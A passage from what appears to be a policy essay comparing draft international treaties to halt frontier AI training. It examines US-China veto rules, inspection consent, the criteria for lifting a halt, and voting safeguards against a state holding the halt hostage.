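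The draft also does not clearly provide for an end to the halt. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV* gives the treaty unlimited duration but gives no body the job of ending it. The council could raise the training limit so high that it no longer restricted anyone, without anyone formally deciding that training was safe, though the treaty's general ban on superintelligence would remain.

### A later version with two vetoes

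Scher and colleagues changed these rules in their November 2025 version. The council initially consists only of the United States and China, and both must agree to any new policy, budget or amendment. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps this arrangement. The two governments could end the halt together, and either could keep it in force alone. Other states could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote.

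The fortieth state in the story would therefore have no veto to trade for concessions. But China could still hold out as both a laggard and a rival, and the United States could hold out against China in the same way. The council may also expand, and each new member would add another veto.

As Scher and colleagues argue, the consensus rule makes the agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds", but it also makes lasting restrictions harder to adopt. The director-general's emergency changes expire after 30 days, and either government could refuse to extend them.

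The two vetoes also apply to routine business. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either government could use this to hold up dozens of ordinary projects during a quarrel over tariffs. In the first draft, the agency's silence for 30 days counted as approval, although the agency could extend the deadline without limit.

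Each government could also veto an inspection of its own facilities. Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which go ahead unless they are blocked, but their version requires the council's consent. Excluding the accused state from the vote would not help in a council of two, because the accuser would then decide alone. Both governments would keep gathering their own intelligence, which would reduce the damage from a blocked inspection.

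The articles that create the two councils have no rule to keep the existing budget or director-general in place if members cannot agree on a replacement. In the later version, either government could leave the director-general's office empty when a term ends, and nobody could then make emergency changes.

### A draft with a rule for lifting

Miotti comes closer to stating how a halt would end. Under his treaty, an international agency may lift the training limit if it acquires "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

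The clause names both a judge and a standard, which MIRI's drafts do not, but it includes no voting rule. The agency also would not exist when the treaty took effect, because states would only promise to negotiate its creation in good faith. A government could therefore delay the end of the halt by delaying the agency's creation. The agency would also research how to control very powerful AI, so it would judge the success of its own work.

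### The risk of making resumption too easy

The main objection to these safeguards is that making resumption harder to block also makes a reckless resumption easier. The objection is serious for some of the safeguards but not for others.

| Safeguard | Effect on an unrelated demand | Effect on a sound safety objection |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets and posts continue | Removes the threat to shut down inspections | None |
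| Separate decision on lifting | Prevents formal links | None |
| Benefits set in advance | Reduces a laggard's reason to delay | Little, if the schedule is nearly neutral |
| Reasons that name a criterion | Excludes open demands | Little, if members can raise new dangers |
| Majority rule for procedure | Prevents the sale of consent to a timetable | Little, if the choice of tests needs consensus |
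| No vote on one's own compliance | Prevents a state from selling consent to a finding against it | Little, if it can still vote on lifting |
| Automatic vote | Limits a lone blocker to delay | Removes a lone objector's veto |
| Reverse consensus on lifting | Leaves a blocker nothing to sell | Lets one state force resumption |

A halt could include the first six safeguards without making unsafe training much easier to resume. But they would not stop a hostage-taker that hid its demand behind a plausible safety doubt. Stopping that would require changing how the parties decide to lift the halt.

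Drafters could make that change less dangerous by requiring two approvals. An independent panel would have to find that researchers had met the criteria, and a large majority of governments would then have to vote to resume. No single government could block the decision once the panel had made that finding.

An objection that named a criterion would still lead to a delay for further tests. Suppose a three-month review would do the members 1 unit of harm and a disaster would do them 1,000. The review would be worth holding if it had more than a one in 1,000 chance of preventing the disaster. But 20 reviews in a row would take five years, so a second review on the same point should require new evidence.

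Much would then depend on the panel. Governments could try to fill it with sympathetic scientists, and even an honest panel could be wrong. Anyone who expects the panel to give way under pressure has a good reason to prefer a consensus rule and accept that members will sometimes have to make concessions to a hostage-taker.

Letting a quarter of the members keep the halt in place would be a reasonable compromise. In a halt with 40 members, a hostage-taker would need nine others to join it. It might buy some of their votes, but that would cost more and be harder to hide than one ambassador's change of mind. Ten governments that sincerely doubted the panel's finding could still keep the halt in place.
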